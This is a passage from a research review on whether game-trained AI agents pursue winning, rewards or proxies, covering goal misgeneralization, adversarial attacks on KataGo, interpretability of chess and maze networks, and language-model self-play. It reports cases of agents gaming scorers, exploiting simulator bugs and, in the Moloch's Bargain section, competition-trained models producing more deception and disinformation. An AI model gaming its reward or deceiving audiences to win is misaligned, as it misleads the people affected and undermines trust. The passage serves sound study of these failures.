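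In a simpler game, apples earn reward, monsters take it away, and shields protect against monsters. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, which nearly always ended while monsters were still around. In 200-step episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters. It still ate some apples, but fewer than an agent trained on long episodes. Training on 100-step episodes removed the problem.

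Another agent was rewarded for chopping down trees and never stopped learning. The trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first, while the agent was still bad at chopping, chopping faster was always better. As it became more skilled, it cut down every tree, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. Further experience could change whatever goal the agent had early on.

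Similar behaviour can arise without reward. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions, each with two unknown numbers that the model had to ask about. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" It is at least as natural to say that Gopher copied a pattern as to say that it had the goal of asking at least one question. The same may be true of some of the game-playing agents. Many of the experiments were also built to produce the failure, as Shah and colleagues point out, so they show that it can happen but not how often.

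### Games designed to mislead

An agent can also miss out on reward in the game it trained on. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) tested a widely used learning algorithm on four games whose early rewards lead away from the best strategy. In one, the path to a few nearby coins closes behind the agent, cutting it off from a larger number. In another, mints are worth a point each until the tenth, which kills the player. In a third, flowers are worth more the longer they grow. As the agent got better at moving quickly from flower to flower, it picked them before they had grown, and its score fell.

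The strangest behaviour appeared in the fourth game, Invest, where a player can give points to bankers, who later return more. The green banker takes three points and gives back five after 30 time steps. In all five training runs, the agent invested with the green banker, ran to a far corner, waited until the payment arrived, and ran back to invest again. It used the top corner in some runs and the bottom one in others. The agent would have earned more by waiting next to the banker.

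Bontrager and colleagues noticed that the agent's walk to the corner took about as long as the payment took to arrive, and suggest that the agent had learned to associate touching the corner with being paid. They compare it to B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which received food at regular intervals whatever they did and developed elaborate dances, as if the dancing brought the food. On this reading, the agent goes to the corner as a mistaken means to reward, not because it likes corners. It could also be acting out of habit, since it had been running to the corner when it got paid. Either explanation could also apply to the coin agent's run to the right.

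### Remedies that followed

More recent research has mostly tried to prevent goal misgeneralization. The company Aligned AI developed a method, which it has not made public, for finding several goals that fit the same training. Armstrong and colleagues, who include members of the company, let an agent explore 50 CoinRun levels, with the coin in new places and no reward. The method then produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person looked at an image typical of each and chose the coin reward. After further training on that reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%.

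In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, instead of a person to give feedback on a maze agent. They gave it information about the partly trained agent's behavior and asked what might go wrong. In 80% of queries, it identified that the cheese and its location always went together. It then compared pairs of the agent's routes through mazes with the cheese in random places, and the researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons. They used the new reward to finish training the agent in the original mazes.

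The method improved results for seven of the ten sizes of the region where the cheese could appear during training. It made no difference when the cheese was always in the same corner. In those mazes, going to the corner always meant reaching the cheese, so even a reward that perfectly distinguished the two goals would have had nothing to correct.

Another approach is to choose the training levels more carefully. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of mazes, and reaching it earns a reward of 1. An agent that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, while one that always goes to the cheese averages 1. Training that is only accurate enough to get within 0.01 of the best average may produce either agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result.

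Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy uses regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. The corner-seeking agent has a regret of 0 in most mazes and 1 in the rare ones with the cheese elsewhere. If a second program picks the levels with the highest regret for training, it will pick only the rare mazes, and the agent's average reward will fall from 0.99 to 0. They prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum, its reward on any mixture of the same levels will be within that margin of the best possible.

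The proof assumes a level-picker that always finds the highest regret, and real ones don't always do this. In two of three small games, ordinary training produced the wrong behaviour until about 10% of the levels distinguished the goals, while in the third about 1% was enough. In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried was reliable at 1%. But one of these methods did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests. It estimated the best possible reward in a level from the best the agent had ever earned there. Where chests are rare, an agent hardly ever earns much by luck, so the estimate could be too low. When the researchers supplied the true maximum, the same method worked even if only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

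All of these remedies add information about which goal the designers meant. The regret method, for example, needs a correct reward in the rare levels. Training on more games of the usual kind would not add this information about winning.

### What carries over to the next task

Agents often train on one task and then another, so a goal learned in an early game might persist into later tasks. Brown found evidence that early goals can persist by training agents in small mazes, each containing an object with one of three colours and one of four shapes. Twelve agents trained on a single object, and another 96 trained on one object and then a second. Brown then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs with 100 attempts at each, and recorded which object it reached first.

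Most agents had consistent preferences between objects, though nothing in training required this. Brown used the Elo system, which also rates chess players, to score each object for each agent. An agent should choose an object rated 200 points above another about 76% of the time. In a larger set of 298 agents, scores based on three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in almost 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent favoured colour when it chose the yellow gem.

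One agent that was trained in mazes to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still went for blue objects and diamonds. The mazes with red crosses contained neither, so the agent had never lost reward by going for them.

Preferences also interfered with each other when two objects shared a feature. A simplified version of Brown's model shows why. Suppose an object's value to the agent is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and training raises both equally until they add up to 10. Training on red diamonds gives red 5 and diamond 5. If red crosses come next, red is already worth 5, so training adds only 2.5 each to red and cross. The agent ends up valuing red at 7.5, diamond at 5 and cross at 2.5. If the order were reversed, cross would end up at 5 and diamond at 2.5.

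The effect is real but small overall. A version of Brown's model that left out the order of training predicted the agents' choices almost as well as the full model, while a version that used only the last task did much worse. The experiment used one kind of network and one learning algorithm, and trained each agent only once.

If these results extend to larger agents, an agent trained on competitive games could keep a preference for whatever it pursued in them, as long as later tasks never penalized that preference. But Brown's agents learned to approach things that looked a certain way. Because winning doesn't look any particular way, an agent might retain a preference for it less easily or not at all.

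### Goals, habits and poor perception

In the coin, maze and key games, an agent with winning as its terminal goal should go for whatever wins, if it can recognize what that is. These agents went for something else, which favours the proxy view over the winning view. The result is weaker evidence about strong game-playing programs, because the researchers chose proxies that matched winning almost perfectly in training, and crude proxies such as taking pieces don't match winning that closely in chess.

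The experiments also don't show that the agents value their proxies for their own sake. A sceptic could say that the coin agent merely has a habit of moving right and jumping over whatever is in the way. The random program got the coin in 55.50% of levels, which shows how well such a habit can do, and a habit would also carry the agent through a permeable wall. Langosco and colleagues have a formal test that compares goal-directed explanations with mechanical ones. They showed that it can distinguish a route-finder heading for the wrong place from a program that has memorized one path, but they wrote both programs by hand for a grid much simpler than CoinRun.

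The agent may also run past the coin because it doesn't recognize it. Someone who always hangs her keys on a hook will go to the hook even when the keys are in plain view on the table, because she wants the keys and hasn't noticed them. The coin agent never needed to recognize coins in training, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to its value estimate. If it can't tell that a coin is there, running past it doesn't show that it prefers the right-hand end to the coin. Looking inside the network, as researchers have done with a maze agent, can help determine what it detects.

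An agent that wanted the coin but expected it at the end of the level would probably start to search when it didn't find it there. Armstrong and colleagues show their standard agent jumping against the wall at the end of a level, with the coin visible behind the agent. This makes it less likely that the agent was looking for the coin in the wrong place. But turning back for a coin had never been rewarded in training, so the agent may not have learned how to do it.

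Researchers could find out whether an agent wants a proxy for its own sake by applying Kenton and colleagues' test to the proxy once the agent knows that the proxy no longer brings reward. The agent with the bad guide could at least see that following the guide lost reward, but nobody tested whether it understood this.

### Winning at a cost in reward

None of these agents had the chance to win by giving up reward. The agent with the bad guide came closest, but it gave up reward to follow its partner, and it also lost at the task. Offering an agent a win that reduces its reward would be the most direct way to separate the winning view from the reward view.

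Suppose an agent learns to race an opponent through mazes to a flag. A symbol at the start shows whether the first or the second to arrive wins, so running to the flag doesn't always win. Winning earns a reward of 1. Each piece of fruit along the way is labeled with a number showing how much reward it gives or takes away, and the agent learns to avoid the negative ones. The researchers then stop training the agent, because further training would teach it to lose, and put the number −1 next to the flag to show that a win will now take away 1.

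An agent that seeks reward should lose on purpose, while one that values winning should still try to finish first or second, whichever the symbol marks as the win. If it runs to the flag regardless of the symbol, it is following a proxy or a habit. The researchers could also vary how much reward the agent gives up by winning, since it might give up 0.1 but not 1. They would need to make sure that winning led to nothing else the agent might want, such as another race.

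An agent that wins despite the price may not have connected the number with the race. Researchers could teach a copy of the agent this connection by training it on some races in which the price matters. Training the original this way would reward it for giving up wins and could remove the motive the experiment is looking for. If the copy learned to take the price into account after a few races, the original probably had most of the necessary skill, which is similar to how Shah and colleagues define capability. This wouldn't prove that the original understood the price when it chose to win. With a language model, a researcher can explain the price in words and ask the model to repeat it back before the game begins.

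## What self-play champions do, and what is found inside them

A champion program's ordinary games give little evidence about its aims. Its moves in already decided games, or against very strange opponents, give more. Researchers have also looked inside several game-playing networks.

### Winning by half a point

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself, rewarded only for whether it won. A half-point win in Go counts as much as a fifty-point win. In his videos on AlphaGo's games against itself, the professional player Michael Redmond often noticed the winning side needlessly losing points near the end. It might lead by 2.5 points with 20 moves to go and win by 0.5, the smallest possible margin, but it never lost a game because of these moves.

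AlphaGo also played oddly when it was behind. In the one game that Lee won, some of its late moves looked very bad to spectators. Such a program scores a thirty-point loss the same as a one-point loss, so it may as well try an invasion that will almost certainly fail.

An agent that cared only about winning would play like this, unlike one that wanted as many points as possible. But the training reward didn't depend on the margin either, so the reward view and the no-goal view predict the same slack moves. The margin also doesn't count in what AlphaGo's successors maximize. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero maximizes its probability of winning, while AlphaZero maximizes the expected result to account for draws.

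David Wu, the main developer of the open-source Go program KataGo, wanted it to care about points as well. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) gives the quantity that KataGo's search tries to maximize, which for a final margin of x points is

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x<sub>0</sub>)/b).

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, b is the width of the board, x<sub>0</sub> is the margin the network predicts when the search begins, and c sets how much points matter. For most of the main training run, c was 0.4.

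Suppose KataGo expects to win by 10 points on a 19 × 19 board. A 10-point win is then worth 1, a 20-point win about 1.12, a half-point win about 0.88 and a half-point loss about −1.13. Winning still matters much more than the margin. But KataGo would give up a certain 10-point win for a gamble between a 20-point win and a half-point loss if the chance of losing were below about 5%, while an agent that cared only about winning would take the certain win.

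Wu added the second term to make KataGo more useful for analysing people's games and for handicap games. Because the term is part of the search, a user could set c to zero and have the same network play only to win. The network's move probabilities would still slightly favour moves that gain points, because it was trained to match the results of searches that included the term.

KataGo's training also varied what counts as a win. White receives extra points, called komi, to make up for moving second. Komi is usually 7.5, but in training it varied around 7, and much more widely in 5% of games. The same final position could therefore be a win for Black in one game and a loss in another, so the network had to take komi into account to predict the winner. This resembles a mild form of the test of changing what counts as a win. It favours the view that KataGo tracks winning rather than territory.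 It doesn't show what KataGo would do under a rule that wasn't in its training, such as one that made the player with fewer points the winner.

### The part of the aim that engineers wrote

AlphaZero's search simulates continuations of a game, favouring moves that it has rarely tried, that have led to high value estimates so far and to which the network assigns a high probability. After these simulations, the program plays a move that the search has tried often.

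Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B a probability of 10%. The first simulations mostly try A. If those simulations reach positions with an average value of 0.1, while the few that try B average 0.5, the search tries B more and more often, and the program will probably play it. This selective method lets AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

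Training taught AlphaZero's network to give higher values to positions that tend to lead to wins. Silver and colleagues wrote the preference for higher values into the code, and training cannot change it. If an engineer reversed the sign of the values on AlphaZero's own turns, the same network would, with enough search, guide the program towards losing.

Whether training produces a goal is therefore a more interesting question for a network that plays without search. AlphaZero's network learns to copy the search's choices, and nothing in its code makes it prefer winning moves. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, has no search, so any aim it has must be learned. It learned first from recordings of human games and then through reinforcement learning, and in 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players, according to *AI and Wargaming* (2020).

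### Agents with rewards of their own

A champion's training doesn't always reward winning directly. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, 2018) describes agents that play capture the flag in Quake III Arena, seeing only the pixels on the screen and the game points. A team wins or loses long after the actions that decided the match, so the result alone is a weak signal to learn from. Each agent therefore also had its own internal reward for events such as capturing a flag.

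*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes two levels of training. Each agent learned to maximize its internal reward, while a second process replaced agents that performed badly with altered copies of better ones, adjusting the internal rewards as it did so. The resulting agents won more often than strong human players, and people surveyed rated them as more collaborative than human teammates.

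At the second level, flags mattered only as a means to winning, but each agent learned from a reward that could lead it to value capturing flags for its own sake. This makes the proxy view more plausible for these agents than for AlphaZero, though they could still have learned to aim at winning the match. A researcher could test this by putting an agent one capture ahead with a minute left and seeing whether it guards the lead or risks it to capture another flag.

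AlphaStar's training included agents that were supposed to beat only certain opponents. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes a league with three types of agent. The main agents played themselves and everyone else in the league, and the final AlphaStar came from this group. League exploiters also played everyone, to find weaknesses shared by the whole league. Main exploiters played only current and past versions of the main agent. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that once a main exploiter won often enough or had trained for long enough, a copy joined the league and the exploiter started again from the version trained on human games.

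A main exploiter could beat the main agent with a trick that wouldn't work on any other opponent. It might then play poorly against everyone else, even if its only aim was to win the games it was given. Weak play in general is therefore poor evidence that an agent doesn't want to win. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of a similar league, reports that in practice AlphaStar's main exploiters could rarely keep up with the main agent as training went on.

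### Riding boxes in hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned reward while they stayed out of sight, and seekers earned it while they could see a hider. The two sides adapted to each other through six distinct phases. Hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, seekers then learned to use ramps to get over the walls, and hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place beforehand.

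Seekers then learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the arena to a shelter, which the researchers hadn't planned. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the ground. Hiders responded by locking every box before the seekers could move.

The simulated game's only rules were the simulator's physics and the reward, so the seekers were not cheating in Suits's sense when they rode boxes. The episode shows that agents trained on results may use any method the environment allows, even if a person wouldn't count it as playing the game. It doesn't show why they do so, because a seeker would ride the box whether it wanted to win, wanted reward or merely repeated what had worked.

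### How weak players beat superhuman programs

Some surprising evidence about a champion's aims comes from its losses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These adversaries played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from their own moves and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. They resemble AlphaStar's main exploiters, except that KataGo did not learn from its defeats.

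The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It left a few stones scattered in KataGo's territory and led KataGo to pass, which let the adversary end the game by passing too. Human players would normally agree that such stones are dead and remove them, but the computer rules count them. KataGo had trained under those rules, so passing was a mistake under the rules it was trained to play by. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

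They then trained a second adversary against the corrected version. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, which KataGo doesn't defend until it's too late. This adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search, even though amateurs beat the adversary. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

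KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but with further training it won 47% of games against an updated KataGo that was searching far enough ahead to be superhuman. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested KataGo after much more of this training, along with two other defences. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The other used a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, trained from scratch. New or retrained adversaries beat all three defences, mostly with variations on the ring.

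In the table, a visit is one step of search, so more visits mean more looking ahead.

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | No search | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2024, after training on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
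| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

One new adversary exploited a different weakness by leading KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from capturing back. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more deeply.

In July 2026, KataGo released its first official version to support transformers, with models stronger than all its earlier ones. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also lost to the ring, so the new design alone probably won't remove the weakness. The researchers suspect self-play is the cause. If a program only meets opponents that play as it does, its training may never lead it to explore such positions.

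### A program that misjudges its position

Lantz took defeats like these as a sign that a Go program has no concept of losing. An alternative explanation is that KataGo aims to win but misjudges the position, so it can play confidently toward a loss.

Wang and colleagues' records of KataGo's predictions support the second explanation. For most of a typical game, KataGo predicts that it has a more than 99% chance of winning. It suddenly switches to predicting defeat, often just one move before it loses the ring. KataGo can therefore distinguish a lost game from a won one, but its predictions change too late.

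More search also lowers the adversary's win rate against the 2022 version of KataGo, from 100% to 72%, presumably because KataGo more often detects the capture in time to avoid it. This is what one would expect from a program that avoids losses it foresees, and the engineers wrote that tendency into the search. The result is much weaker evidence about the aims of the network, which lost every game without search.

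KataGo will lose a thousand games in the same way, while most people would become suspicious after two or three. This shows only that KataGo doesn't learn between games. A person who couldn't form new memories might also fall for the same trick every day while still trying to win.

A third explanation is that KataGo pursues a proxy, such as keeping large groups that look safe. Losing the ring usually means losing the game, so the attack can't show whether KataGo pursues this proxy or winning itself. But strong Go programs readily give up large groups when doing so wins, so the proxy would have to be much subtler than that. In a network that only estimates results, it may also be hard to say how a mistaken estimate of winning differs from an accurate estimate of something else.

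### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

Researchers can look for goals inside a network by studying its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a position. A common method is to train a probe, a simple model that predicts some fact from the activations. If the probe predicts accurately, the network contains information about that fact, though the network may not use that information.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that probes could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, even though it was trained without human games. Many of these concepts appeared during the same short period of training in which AlphaZero's knowledge of openings grew quickly. Commentators had already recognized familiar ideas in AlphaZero's moves. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) mentions that AlphaZero used zugzwang against Stockfish. Zugzwang is a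 situation in which a player would be better off not moving.

AlphaZero's network also contains chess concepts that people don't know. For *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers extracted new concepts from the network and showed four of the world's top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four then found AlphaZero's ideas more often than before.

These results show what a network knows, not what its goals are. A network would need to keep track of pieces whether it valued capturing them as an end in itself or used that information only to predict who will win.

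### Looking ahead without search

A network might also represent its own future moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such representations in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that works much like AlphaZero. They removed the search and studied only the network that proposes moves, which is still a very strong player. This network has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. They gave it about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve but a smaller version could not.

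In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. To test whether the network was using the rook's future move, the researchers changed the position slightly so that the best move was different. They then copied the activations for a single square from the altered position into the original one. In one of the middle layers, copying the activations for the square where White's second move would land reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88 across all the puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying the most influential of the unrelated squares reduced them by only 0.55.

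The researchers also found a connection that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Setting a single number in this connection to zero reduced the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could read the player's move after next from the activations with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and considers more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

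This is good evidence that the network plans, which counts against the version of the no-goal view in which it only matches moves to familiar patterns. But the researchers chose puzzles with a single winning line, so a plan to win would look the same as a plan to reach a closely related proxy.

### Solutions the network finds and then drops

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that Leela's network can find a winning move in an earlier layer and then play a different one. They worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer chose the solution but the final output was a different move. The network still represented the later moves of the solution, so its look-ahead was working. About 87% of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in about two-thirds of them the network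 played a quiet move instead.

Leela's network has two outputs, one for choosing moves and one for predicting the result. In 97% of these puzzles, it predicted a better result from the correct move than from the move it chose. The agent that ran past the coin had a similar disagreement between its two parts.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers had learned a preference for safe play. They found a direction in the activations that made the network pay more attention to the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations the opposite way. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had dropped. On a separate set of ordinary puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

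The reward did not cause these mistakes. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the dropped puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play that move. The positions probably never came up in training. In the games Leela did train on, safe play usually went along with winning, and the network kept playing safe in rare positions where that wasn't best.

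This is the clearest sign of a proxy inside a champion's network. It could still be a habit of caution, because the experiment doesn't show that the network would seek safety in new ways. The complete program also does better than its network alone, since it finds the dropped solutions given enough time to search.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke a newer Leela network's computations into thousands of simpler parts, called features. In one position, White could give checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues traced the checkmate's low probability to features that put too much weight on what one of White's own pawns was defending, which fits the earlier finding about caution.

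They also found features that become active across the whole board when the network predicts a very good or very bad result. In a sample of cases where a feature for very good results was active, the predicted value was above 0.8 about 90% of the time. Such a feature seems to represent the network's value estimate, but it may have no influence on the choice of move. To find out, a researcher could make the feature more active whenever the network considers a certain bad move and see whether the network then plays it.

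### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

Sokoban is a single-player puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto target squares. The agent can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with no built-in way to simulate the puzzle. They considered the agent to be planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences and acted on them.

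Researchers trained probes to predict whether a game-playing agent would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. The probes did far better when given the agent's activations than when given only the board. Together, the predictions formed paths from boxes to targets. In some levels, the agent began with a short route, found that it was blocked and replaced it with a longer one. By writing a different plan into the activations, the researchers could steer the agent into carrying it out.

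*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a network that builds paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and backs up when a path meets an obstacle. On a board 40 squares wide, its plans faded after 10 to 15 squares and it failed to solve the level. When the researchers adjusted the network's weights so that plans could spread further, it succeeded.

Because these networks build plans backward from the targets, they represent where a plan should end, which is closer to a represented goal than anything the researchers found in Leela. This evidence doesn't establish whether getting boxes onto targets is the agent's terminal goal, because an agent that solved puzzles only as a means to something else would need the same plan.

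### Moving the cheese inside the agent

The clearest demonstration of this kind is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), which examines one of the mouse agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. The paper identifies 11 sets of activations that seemed to track where the cheese was. Raising a single activation that corresponded to another part of the maze often sent the mouse there instead.

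They measured the effect from 0 to 1, based on how likely the mouse was to follow the path to the chosen square. In mazes 13 squares wide, editing one of the 11 sets gave an average of 0.647, and editing all of them gave 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network probably had other ways of tracking the cheese.

The edit changed where the mouse went, but it may have done so by changing a belief rather than a goal. Someone who hears that a bakery has moved will walk to the new address, still wanting bread. The edited mouse may also have still been seeking cheese, but in the wrong place. To change its goal, researchers would have to make it head for a different object without altering its information about the cheese.

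A similar experiment on a chess network would be harder. Checkmate wins in every game the network trains on, so it may only need to tell good positions from bad ones, without separately representing what counts as winning. KataGo may be a better subject because it has to keep track of komi, which affects how many points a win requires. Researchers could look for the activations that record this number, edit them mid-game and see whether KataGo starts taking risks in a position that is already won.

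## Language models trained or told to win

Unlike AlphaZero's network, a language model learns to predict text before it is trained on a game. That text includes rulebooks, match reports and stories about cheats, so the model can already describe or imitate both someone who would do anything to win and someone who plays only for fun. Training it to win might give it a new goal, or might just make it act more often like a kind of person it could already imitate.

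A language model can also adopt winning as a goal because someone asks it to, without any training on games. The temporary-end view fitted AlphaZero badly, but it is much more plausible for a model that plays chess hard when told to and then helps with a tax form. A language model may also be competitive before any game training, so competitive behaviour afterwards is evidence about the training only if researchers also measured it beforehand.

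### Self-play in words

Several groups have used self-play to improve language models' reasoning. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used tic-tac-toe, a very simple form of poker and a negotiation game. One model plays both sides, and its prompt tells it which player it is. On each turn it writes out some reasoning and then a move. A win earns a reward of 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Training uses the basic policy-gradient formula, but first subtracts from each reward the model's running average for that side of that game.

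Going first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, so training subtracts the model's average score when going first or second from the result of each game. If the model averages 0.4 when it goes first and −0.4 when it goes second, a draw counts as −0.4 for the first player and +0.4 for the second. The draw then makes the first player's moves less likely and the second player's more likely. Subtracting the average doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes learning steadier. Without it, the models stopped writing out any reasoning after about 200 training steps.

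The training improved reasoning outside the games. Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, went from an average of 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning. Training it instead to copy 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the average only to 39.7%. Training on poker alone raised it to 43.4%, nearly as much as training on all three games. Liu and colleagues found examples of habits that carried over from the games to mathematics, such as working through cases one at a time and calculating expected values.

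In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write new games, starting from the three that SPIRAL used. One model wrote the rules and another turned them into code. A third model wrote its own version from the same rules, and the researchers discarded the game if the two versions ever gave different results. This produced 26 new games and 336 variants. Some variants change only how the text shows the board, while others change the rules, for example by forbidding the centre square on the first move.

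The same small model first learned to copy a larger model's play in these games, which raised its average on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5% to 62.5%. Self-play with a reward for winning then added only 2.4 points, bringing the average to 64.9%. For comparison, Li and colleagues trained the small model to copy an equal amount of the larger model's reasoning that had nothing to do with games. This raised the average from 45.5% to 60.8%, about nine-tenths of the improvement from copying games.

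Two other projects borrow the idea of self-play but don't use an ordinary game. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes one model that alternates between two roles, a Challenger that writes requests and a Solver that answers them. A separate model scores the answers. The Solver's reward is the score and the Challenger's is its negative, so the Challenger gains by writing requests that the Solver answers badly.

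This contest sometimes produced nonsense. With one scoring model, the Solver learned to answer most requests with Python code, whether or not they asked for it. Kuba and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a second score, for the quality of the exchange, and giving it to both roles. Suppose a garbled request lowers the Solver's score from 5 to 1 and the quality score from 6 to 1. The Challenger gains 4 from the first drop but loses 5 from the second, so it ends up worse off. Because both roles now benefit from a higher quality score, the game is no longer zero-sum.

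The trained model followed instructions about as well as one trained by reinforcement learning on Alpaca, an existing set of requests. A judge preferred its answers to the original model's in 40.6% of comparisons, and preferred the Alpaca-trained model's in 40.9%. A model compared with itself would win a third of the time, because the comparison allows ties. Kuba and colleagues did not design these tests to measure mathematical reasoning, so the result isn't comparable with SPIRAL's.

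*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) moved further from competition. One model writes small training tasks as computer programs, each with a hint, and then tries to solve them with and without the hint. As solver, it earns reward for completing the task. As designer, it earns the difference the hint makes. If the solver completes a task 20% of the time alone and 90% of the time with the hint, the designer earns 0.7. An impossible or trivial task earns the designer nothing. Across eight tests, a model with 30 billion parameters trained this way scored an average of 5.3 points higher than the best alternative that used a fixed set of tasks. It also improved at using software tools, by 13.9 points on one test. Neither role can win in any ordinary sense, since both do well when a task is hard but learnable.

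These four projects tested models on reasoning, unfamiliar games, instruction following and tool use. They did not measure whether a model had become keener to win or less honest when it wasn't playing. Better reasoning is consistent with every account of the trained agent. The habits that carried over from SPIRAL's games are, if anything, what the no-goal view would predict, since a model can learn to work through cases without acquiring a goal.

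GameSmith's variants bear slightly on the question. Some of them change what decides the result, so a model has to read the rules to find out how to win, much as KataGo has to take komi into account. This makes it less likely that the model just learned one pattern of play. But every variant rewards the winner, so they can't distinguish wanting to win from wanting reward.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

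El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured the honesty of two open models, Qwen and Llama, after training them to win over simulated audiences. Each model had about eight billion parameters. In three separate contests, the models wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts based on news articles. Another language model played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, each of whom compared two messages and picked one.

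In the simpler training method, the model writes two messages about the same product, the audience votes, and the model learns to produce the message that got more votes, along with the reasoning that led to it. The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each member of the audience thought of the two messages. El and Zou used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and a different 1,024 for testing. A stronger language model then checked the messages for false or harmful content.

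In El and Zou's main results, bad behaviour rose along with success. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. They report that this happened even when they told the models to stay truthful.

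These pairs are less closely matched than they look. The sales figure comes from Llama trained by copying winners, while the deception figure comes from Llama trained with text feedback. In the election pair, the vote figure comes from Llama and the disinformation figure from Qwen. The gains were measured in head-to-head comparisons with the untrained model, so a 6.3% rise in sales means the audience chose the trained model's pitch in 56.3% of comparisons. The table gives matched figures for training with text feedback, along with the share of messages that contained false claims.

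| Contest | Model | Win rate against untrained version | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
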